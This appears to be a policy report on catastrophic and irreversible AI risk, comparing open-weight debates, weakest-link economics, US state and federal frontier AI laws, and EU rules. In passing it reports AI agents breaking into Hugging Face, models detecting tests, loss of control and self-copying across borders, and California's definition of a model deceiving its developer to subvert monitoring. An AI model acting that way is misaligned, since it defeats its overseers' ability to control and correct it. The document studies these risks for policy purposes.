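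People stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the United Nations panel of 40 experts does not take that as assurance that people could stop more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about the risk as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It is still conjecture that a system could keep itself running for months while governments and companies tried to shut it down.

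Extinction fails all four questions, since nobody would be left to respond. A lasting seizure of power could fail them too. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or when soldiers and officials stopped obeying, and the fear is that AI could replace those soldiers and officials. Concern about both outcomes rests on arguments about what future systems might be able to do.

### Slow dependence

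Dependence on AI may have no single moment of failure. A hospital or bank that has just adopted an AI system could stop using it with only some inconvenience. Stopping becomes much harder once the organisation no longer trains people to do the work and has connected other systems to the AI. Each step may be reasonable and reversible when somebody takes it, but going back gets harder as the steps add up.

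So far the evidence concerns individuals. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions initial findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages people to trust results without enough scrutiny. These findings are far from showing that a whole society could become unable to reverse its reliance on AI. A narrower risk seems more pressing, which is that AI developers' staff could lose the skill to check AI systems without help from other AI systems. Developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Losing that skill would make them less able to respond to every other failure in the table.

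### Is one unrecoverable case enough?

Society could repair, compensate for or absorb nearly all the AI harms known so far, and many people think policy should reflect that. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It still advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved. In the summer of 2026 an open letter stressed the importance of open-weight models, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

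Supporters of open release argue that it speeds up defence because anyone can study an open model, and a small company or a poor country can use one to protect its systems without asking permission. An industry letter in August, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, though the signatories also expected more attacks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a broader case for access. Linford (2026), in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, quotes him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for that access.

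The opposing view is that past recoverable harms are weak evidence about unrecoverable ones, and that a single unrecoverable harm could outweigh all the benefits. Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time people properly understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Bengio and colleagues see a dilemma, because governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work.

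The record deserves a lot of weight for fraud and most hacking, where failures are frequent and defenders can learn from them, but much less for engineered pandemics. A developer can release withheld weights later but cannot recall weights it has already released, so withholding them has option value. Researchers and defenders, however, must do without them in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* proposes deciding model by model, with more openness for models that have passed a rigorous risk assessment. That seems right, but it depends on tests that can identify the dangerous models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests have become less reliable because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

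### What the law counts as a catastrophe

American legislators have mostly defined catastrophe by its size. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and other bills have used 100 deaths, according to CSIS. These thresholds don't depend on whether the harm can be undone. Both human extinction and a $2 billion software failure that engineers fixed in two weeks would meet them. Gradual dependence on AI might never do so, and a theft of model weights would count only through the deaths or damage it might lead to.

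Thresholds based on size are practical because officials can count deaths and add up costs, whereas judging reversibility requires a forecast that people will disagree about. Very large harms are also more likely to be permanent, so the thresholds probably catch many irreversible harms along with some reversible ones.

The European Union's definition of a serious incident mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure. It covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of that infrastructure, along with deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition determines what companies must report after something has gone wrong. The EU's code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, which will often be too soon to know whether the disruption is permanent.

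Other provisions deal with reversibility without using the word. S.B. 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. This requirement was one of the bill's most controversial parts, and CSIS finds nothing like it in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to protect model weights from theft, but this does not stop a developer from publishing the weights itself.

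## Can one lax jurisdiction undo the care of the others?

A California law can require developers to secure their model weights, but it cannot bind a foreign developer that does no business in California and publishes equally capable weights for anyone to download. Stricter jurisdictions can make up for a lax one against some dangers but not others, depending on how their precautions combine.

### Sums, minimums and maximums

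A public good is something that everyone can use without leaving less for anyone else, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the contribution of person i, and X is the amount that everybody ends up with, the three rules are:

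- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three people contribute 1, 2 and 6 units, everybody gets 9 units under the first rule, 1 under the second and 6 under the third.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example of a weakest link, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so a three-metre dyke protects its builder no better than his neighbour's one-metre dyke does.

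In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global public goods in much the same way. Some need a single best effort, some depend on the countries that contribute least, and some depend on the combined efforts of all countries. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but eradicating smallpox took every country, because any country that still had it could have reinfected the rest. *The Corona-Pandemic* argues similarly that a country or an American state that relaxes its Covid-19 controls and sets off an outbreak harms all the others.

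Many real cases fall between these rules. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if only the smallest contribution counts. Cornes (2007) uses "weaker link" for less extreme versions, in which the least careful person matters most but the others still matter.

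### One careless place among ten

Suppose that ten places each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hit all of them, and that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. That leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. If place i has a chance pᵢ of causing it, the total is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

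| Chance in each place | Chance of a shared catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 10% | 10.8% |
| All ten at 10% | 65.1% |

Suppose ten jurisdictions each have an independent 1% risk of causing an irreversible AI failure that harms everyone, which makes the total risk 9.6%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% but the tenth lets its risk rise to 10%, the total rises to 10.8%. Even if the nine cut their risk to zero, the total would still be 10%. Their care is not wasted, though. If the tenth stays at 1%, cutting the other nine to 0.1% lowers the total to 1.9%.

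A shared catastrophe is a weaker-link problem rather than a pure weakest-link one, so careful jurisdictions still have reason to stay careful when another is lax. On Anarchia, where the lowest dyke determines the whole island's protection, an islander with a lax neighbour can lower his own dyke to the same height and lose no protection. But when each jurisdiction has its own chance of causing the catastrophe, each one that relaxes adds to the danger. If the nine careful jurisdictions all copied the lax tenth, the risk would rise from 10.8% to 65.1%.

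Some proposals for AI do allow this kind of matching. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reports that under a proposal from Anthropic, a developer could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without them. A developer might defend this by arguing that it is also dangerous for the most careless company to have the most capable model. That may be true, but the careful developer would have to be confident that its lead did more good than its missing safeguards did harm.

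### Will the careful places stay careful?

Hirshleifer argued that people undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are summed, and more under the best-shot rule. A neighbour's dyke doesn't protect someone who hasn't built his own, whereas people are happy to let somebody else deal with the asteroid. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory.

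The difficulty is trust. In a textbook game that Brooks reproduces, two people can each pay 1, and each receives 2 only if both pay. Paying is worthwhile if the other person is more than 50% likely to pay. If ten people played and all had to pay for anyone to receive 2, each would need to be about 93% sure of each of the other nine, assuming they decided independently.

In *All It Takes Is One*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange tested groups of ten university students in Vienna. Each student had 20 tokens, and everyone in a group would lose €15 unless the group contributed enough. In the weakest-link version, every member had to reach a threshold, while in the sum version only the total counted. Students could announce non-binding pledges before deciding how much to contribute.

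When the students knew that the threshold was 15 tokens each, nine out of ten weakest-link groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 10 and 20, the average chance of success was 15%. Average contributions hardly changed, but 5% of the students gave nothing, and under the weakest-link rule nobody could make up for them. In the sum version, the success rate fell only from 60% to an average of 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

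In earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, the success rate fell from 80% to 7% when the threshold was uncertain, even though contributions were added together. Mengesha cites climate games of this kind to argue that uncertainty leads AI developers to underinvest in safety. The Vienna results suggest that the problem may be narrower, and worst where one participant can make the whole group fail. Those results come from students playing for small stakes, with about ten groups in each version, so we can infer little about governments from the percentages. Still, frontier AI looks more like the harder version of the game, because nobody knows how much precaution is enough.

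Governments' good intentions may not solve this problem. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they could avoid and would all be better off avoiding. Communication can help. In experiments with students, only 30% of weakest-link groups reached a known threshold without pledges, compared with 90% when they had made pledges. When the threshold was uncertain, pledges raised the average chance of success only from 2% to 15%.

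Mengesha proposes a public registry, similar to a system of pledges, where AI developers, cloud companies and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. If the experiment's results carry over to AI, the registry would help most when its members had also agreed on a standard to meet.

### Which AI risks have a weak link?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this branch of economics to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that companies may spend too little on safety because they bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to others, and that countries may do the same. But safety has several parts, and contributions don't combine in the same way for all of them. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) stresses that problems differ according to whether one actor's effort is enough or many must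 contribute.

Keeping model weights from being published or stolen is close to a pure weakest-link problem. If three developers have models with the same dangerous ability, a leak from one gives that ability to whoever gets the file, however well the other two guard their weights. A release matters less if the model is weaker than those already in circulation, so the weakest link is the least careful developer near the frontier.

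If an AI system can copy itself across borders, loss of control in one lax jurisdiction could also undo the care of the others, because it would hardly matter which country the system escaped from.

Safety research is a best-shot good because if one team finds a reliable way to audit a model for hidden aims and publishes it, every other team can use it. Ten teams that each have a 10% chance of finding one have a 65.1% chance that at least one succeeds. More trials make any rare event more likely, which is also why ten careless jurisdictions are so dangerous.

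Best-shot goods are also the goods people most want somebody else to pay for. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might act as a "privileged group", with enough at stake to fund the work whatever other countries do. But they add that some safety methods make AI systems more capable, so a government may prefer to keep those methods secret. One team may be enough to find an audit method, but it prevents a catastrophe only where developers use it, and for the most serious risks even the least careful developer has to adopt it.

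For many everyday harms, one lax state does not undo the care of the others. A state that ignores unfair AI screening of job applicants, or bad chatbots in its schools, mostly hurts its own residents, and its neighbours can learn from its mistakes. The laboratories argument applies to these harms about as well as it did to seat belts.

Other risks cross borders, but a country can partly shut them out. Brooks points out that an islander on Anarchia can also build a dyke along the inland edge of his property. If two people split a square island evenly, each needs a dyke three times the length of the island's side instead of twice, but he no longer depends on his neighbour's dyke to stay dry. In the same way, a country can fix its own software, replace its vulnerable encryption and screen orders for synthetic DNA, however lax the others are.

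Separate protection usually costs more than joint protection. If one islander builds a dyke around his own land and the other then uses the shared inner wall as part of his, they build five side-lengths in total, while a joint dyke around the island needs only four. No country has a barrier of its own that it could rely on against a contagious disease or an AI system outside anyone's control.

### How many places could be the weak link?

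For now, only a few jurisdictions could undo the care of the others. A leak from a frontier developer can happen only in a country that has one, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Two or three governments could therefore prevent most leaks and losses of control, even if nearly two hundred others did nothing.

More places will be able to train capable models as computing gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. If each place has a 1% risk of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 3.0% with three places and 39.5% with fifty. To keep the total at 3%, each of the fifty would have to cut its own risk to about 0.06%.

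The number of countries where a catastrophe could start is already higher for misuse, because once a developer has published a model's weights, people can misuse it even in a country that has never trained a model. A virus made there could spread everywhere. Careful countries therefore have a selfish reason to help pay for precautions in poorer ones, although sharing safety methods may also mean sharing the capabilities that come with them.

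Blomquist and colleagues suggest that international safety rules could grow out of national ones, roughly as they did in nuclear power, aviation and food safety. There may be time for this because there are few frontier developers. But accidents and contamination scares drove much of the progress in those industries, which makes them a poor model for risks where the first serious accident might leave no chance to improve the rules.

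### When a strict rule crosses the border

A careful jurisdiction can sometimes raise safety standards elsewhere as well as at home. If it has many customers, companies will often obey its rule in order to sell there, and may then follow the rule everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence over matters such as data protection. An older name for much the same thing, the California effect, comes from that state's rules on car emissions. Thierer cites work by Evangelos Razis and James Cooper that finds the California effect "alive and well" in AI.

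For frontier models the effect could be strong, because a change in how a developer trains a model affects all of the model's customers. The effect is weaker where a developer can comply by adding a filter for one country.

Companies can also withhold products from a strict jurisdiction. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text Llama models in the European Union because it found the regulation there too unpredictable. Withholding a product may protect Europeans from everyday harms, but it also denies them the product's benefits. It does little about a severe danger from published weights, which anyone outside Europe could still download and misuse. A developer might also move its staff or training to a more lenient country, but it would still have to follow the stricter country's rules on what it can sell there unless it gave up those customers.

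The Brussels effect therefore works best on companies that want to sell to cautious customers. It has little influence on a developer that gives its weights away, serves only its home market or keeps its most capable model for internal use. The weak link could well be such a developer.

### Who may decide for everybody else?

Critics of strict state rules see their reach as a reason to stop states from making them. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that the US Constitution forbids a state to project its laws into another. Developers train a frontier model over several months and cannot make a separate one for each state. A New York law that changes how a model is trained therefore changes the model for people in Texas, who had no vote on the law. Frazier notes that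 the sponsor of New York's bill said it would protect the whole country and the world, and he treats this as a tacit admission that the state was regulating beyond its borders. He would rather have companies do the experimenting, partly through regulatory sandboxes, in which they test products under flexible rules and share information with officials.

Thierer, who has written with Frazier about the same problem, suggests that Congress override state rules on frontier models and their developers, while states continue to punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws on matters such as discrimination and consumer protection. He says federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that states lack. He also quotes Dan Burk, who warned in 1997 that if online services everywhere followed the strictest state's rule, no state could try a lighter one.

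The legal part of this objection is less certain. Frazier acknowledges that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution contains the prohibition, and that the Supreme Court has given little clear guidance. Defenders of state law can point to *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, but the justices refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it affects business elsewhere. Frazier's point about training distinguishes AI from pork, since a farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California, but a developer cannot train part of a model for New York. However, a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident need not change the training.

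Defenders also have an answer to the complaint that Texans did not vote for New York's law. They reply that a careless developer in Texas might impose risks on New Yorkers, who did not vote for those risks either. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, the principle counts against lax rules with effects across borders as much as against strict ones. It is a good argument for a national rule and a weaker one for leaving the matter to the companies.

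Thierer's distinction between use and development works for local harms, because a state can punish an employer who misuses a hiring program and other employers will take notice. It works badly for irreversible failures, because a law against misuse takes effect after the misuse, when the weights may already be on thousands of computers. Leaving the rules on development to Congress would make sense if it then wrote adequate ones, but Frazier says in The Regulatory Review that Congress has no obligation to act and that its inaction gives the states no extra power. If Congress blocked the states and did nothing else, the laxest possible rule on development would apply nationwide.

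## What have US states tried, and how has Washington responded?

By early December 2026, Congress had considered several bills on frontier models but passed none, and it had not blocked the states from writing their own rules. California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law, but only California's was in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect a year later.

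### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The first and strictest bill was California's S.B. 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with retrained versions that used at least 10^25 operations and $10 million. According to CSIS, the bill would have placed duties on developers, outside auditors and operators of large computing clusters. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and to report incidents within 72 hours. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

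In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for covering more models, but the law he signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Legislators dropped an early provision that would have had the state's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers if they became dangerous. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year.

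### Three laws from one template

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Newsom signed that law, S.B. 53, on 29 September 2025. A California Legislature bill analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The law relies mainly on the safety framework, a document explaining which severe risks a developer tests for, what limits it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

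The law has more force than its light-touch label suggests because companies must follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, releasing such a model would break the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken that promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one.

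New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Earlier versions would have required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced much of the bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

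Illinois came third. Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on 6 July 2026, telling the audience that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", as the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. The main terms are as follows:

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 |
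|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | Frontier developers |
| FLOP threshold | More than 10^26, including later modifications | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
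| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
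| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of S.B. 315, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. CSIS gives January 2027 for California and 15 days for Illinois. The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed version of the bill.

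The differences between the three laws are mostly small, and the only large one is the Illinois audit. All three define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register and to share the cost of enforcement, while California does neither. New York's regulator can write detailed rules of its own. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* contrasts this with California, where the legislature has to approve changes to the definitions.

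California and Illinois have also stopped their own cities from experimenting. California's act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both states want to regulate without interference from Washington, but they may be restricting their cities for much the same reasons that Washington gives for restricting states.

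Two other bills were still pending when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 largely follows California. Michigan H.B. 4668 would require outside audits and would apply to developers that spend over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. CSIS thinks these thresholds were meant to cover DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model. The Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

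### What counts as a reportable incident

A frontier developer in California must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
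3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion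 or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the fourth kind of incident covers a near miss, an event that does little damage but shows how a much worse one could happen. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer does not have to report it until someone is hurt. This gap is serious because nobody can undo the theft, and defenders who hear of it only after an injury will have lost time to prepare. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

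The law's section on whistleblowers has a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts of model weights that cause loss of property, but this does not widen what the company must report. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act had a broader test, covering certain events if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition, and Illinois uses it too. New York and Illinois therefore require companies to report the same few events as California, but sooner.

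### What the Illinois auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

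The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. To protect secrets, the company may stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. These compromises are familiar from financial auditing and may work tolerably well here.

The bigger limitation is that the auditor does not have to judge whether a company's safety framework would contain a dangerous model. The audit covers whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls are adequate for that. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass. The audit would still be valuable for catching companies that break their commitments, because outsiders can rarely see inside them.

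CSIS worries that placing duties on auditors may discourage independent researchers from auditing at all. The engrossed Illinois bill sets penalties only for developers, so researchers may be less deterred than CSIS fears.

### The strict experiments never ran

CSIS concludes that the states' strictest experiments "have failed to gain traction" while the milder ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. This fairly describes the politics. The shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers disappeared after S.B. 1047. New York dropped its ban on deploying high-risk models. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

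But these provisions were never tested, because a governor vetoed them or legislators deleted them. Oklahoma's ice law ran long enough to give the two sides some results to argue about. From S.B. 1047, legislators learned what the industry and the governor would not accept, but not whether companies could build a reliable shutdown mechanism, what it would cost, or whether it would ever be useful. Political rejection was not final either, since the audit requirement that California and New York had rejected survived in Illinois.

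Several of the rules that states dropped could have stopped someone from doing something dangerous, while the surviving rules mostly produce information. Information is often enough when people can correct a mistake after learning about it, but it helps much less when the mistake can't be undone, as with published weights. California requires a developer to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the report can legally appear at the same time as the weights, when it is too late for anyone to object.

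CSIS gives the example of Anthropic, which chose in April 2026 to offer its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled that choice, and CSIS notes that another company might have decided differently.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with the milder laws. Legislators who don't know which precautions work may do harm by writing the wrong ones into law, and they can add stricter duties once they have seen how companies respond. A mild law therefore has some option value, but how much depends on whether the reports reveal a serious danger in time to act on it. The narrow definition of an incident makes that less likely.

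### Washington tries to stop the states

The first and bluntest federal attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which Congress considered in 2025 as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and then dropped. ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time, so the moratorium would have restricted states for more than three times as long as ChatGPT had been available.

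The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without new legislation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds for AI projects. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop states from adopting new ones, as Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

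The administration's attitude shifted somewhat after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order that would allow the release of powerful models only after they were "proven safe". The order issued in June 2026 only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. The White House still wanted Congress to override the states.

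California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision but also requires the federal rule to include outside audits. These provisions could spare companies duplicate reports without Congress overriding state laws.

### From a three-year override to the FRONTIER Act

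On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would override state rules on developing AI models for three years and set federal rules for frontier models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

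A document from Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version. Roll Call (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections from industry, civil society and labour.

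In July they replaced the frontier part of the draft with a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Although it would override state laws, it is in most respects stricter than any of them. It has three tiers:

- All developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish a report with each new model.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit.
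- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed "independent verification organization".

The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with hardly any sales, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million. The bill would also close the gap in the states' definition of an incident by requiring developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

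CSIS traces the idea of verification organisations to recent laws in Virginia and Connecticut. These organisations would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which the Illinois auditors are not required to do. Under the bill, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a sensible minimum, but it ignores the option value of waiting, so a model could pass even when a delay would be better.

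The bill also revives something like the shutdown power, but gives it to the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. This would be the first American power to stop a frontier model's release specifically because of catastrophic risk. It would be most useful before the developer published the weights, but officials might not recognise the risk as "imminent" until afterwards.

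In exchange, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and S.B. 315 as the targets. States would keep their general laws, rules on AI use and laws protecting children. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had been uneasy about the June draft but praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

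Whether this would be a good bargain depends mainly on how well the federal government did its job. The federal duties are stronger than the states' and would apply nationwide. But the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be in charge of the rules, could raise the coverage thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If cheaper models became dangerous, as Newsom had feared, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and the states could not fill the gap in the meantime.

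More proposals followed in the autumn. The Senate had its own draft in September, and in November Trahan produced a revision that would make the federal standard a minimum and keep stronger state rules. There was also an outline for a SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December.

Unless Congress acts within weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027. On the same date, California's Office of Emergency Services begins its anonymised, aggregated yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

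## How do the EU, British and Chinese approaches differ?

Under the American state laws, the company decides whether to release a model and must explain its precautions. Chinese officials, by contrast, test a public chatbot with questions before allowing it to launch. The European Union requires developers to follow a risk procedure and can fine them for skipping it. British government scientists test some of the world's most capable models, but only if the companies agree.

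### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some documentation from every developer of a general-purpose model and puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. This power answers Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047, but only if someone identifies the small but dangerous model in time.

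The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it meets these duties some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by that August. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

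Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a safety framework, as in California, that sets the levels of risk at which it will take particular precautions. For each model, it then considers at least four dangers: loss of control, serious cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with the levels it has set. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Before launch, it must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

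The company sets its own limits, as it does in Illinois. But the AI Office, unlike an Illinois auditor, can decide that the company's framework is too weak and demand more.

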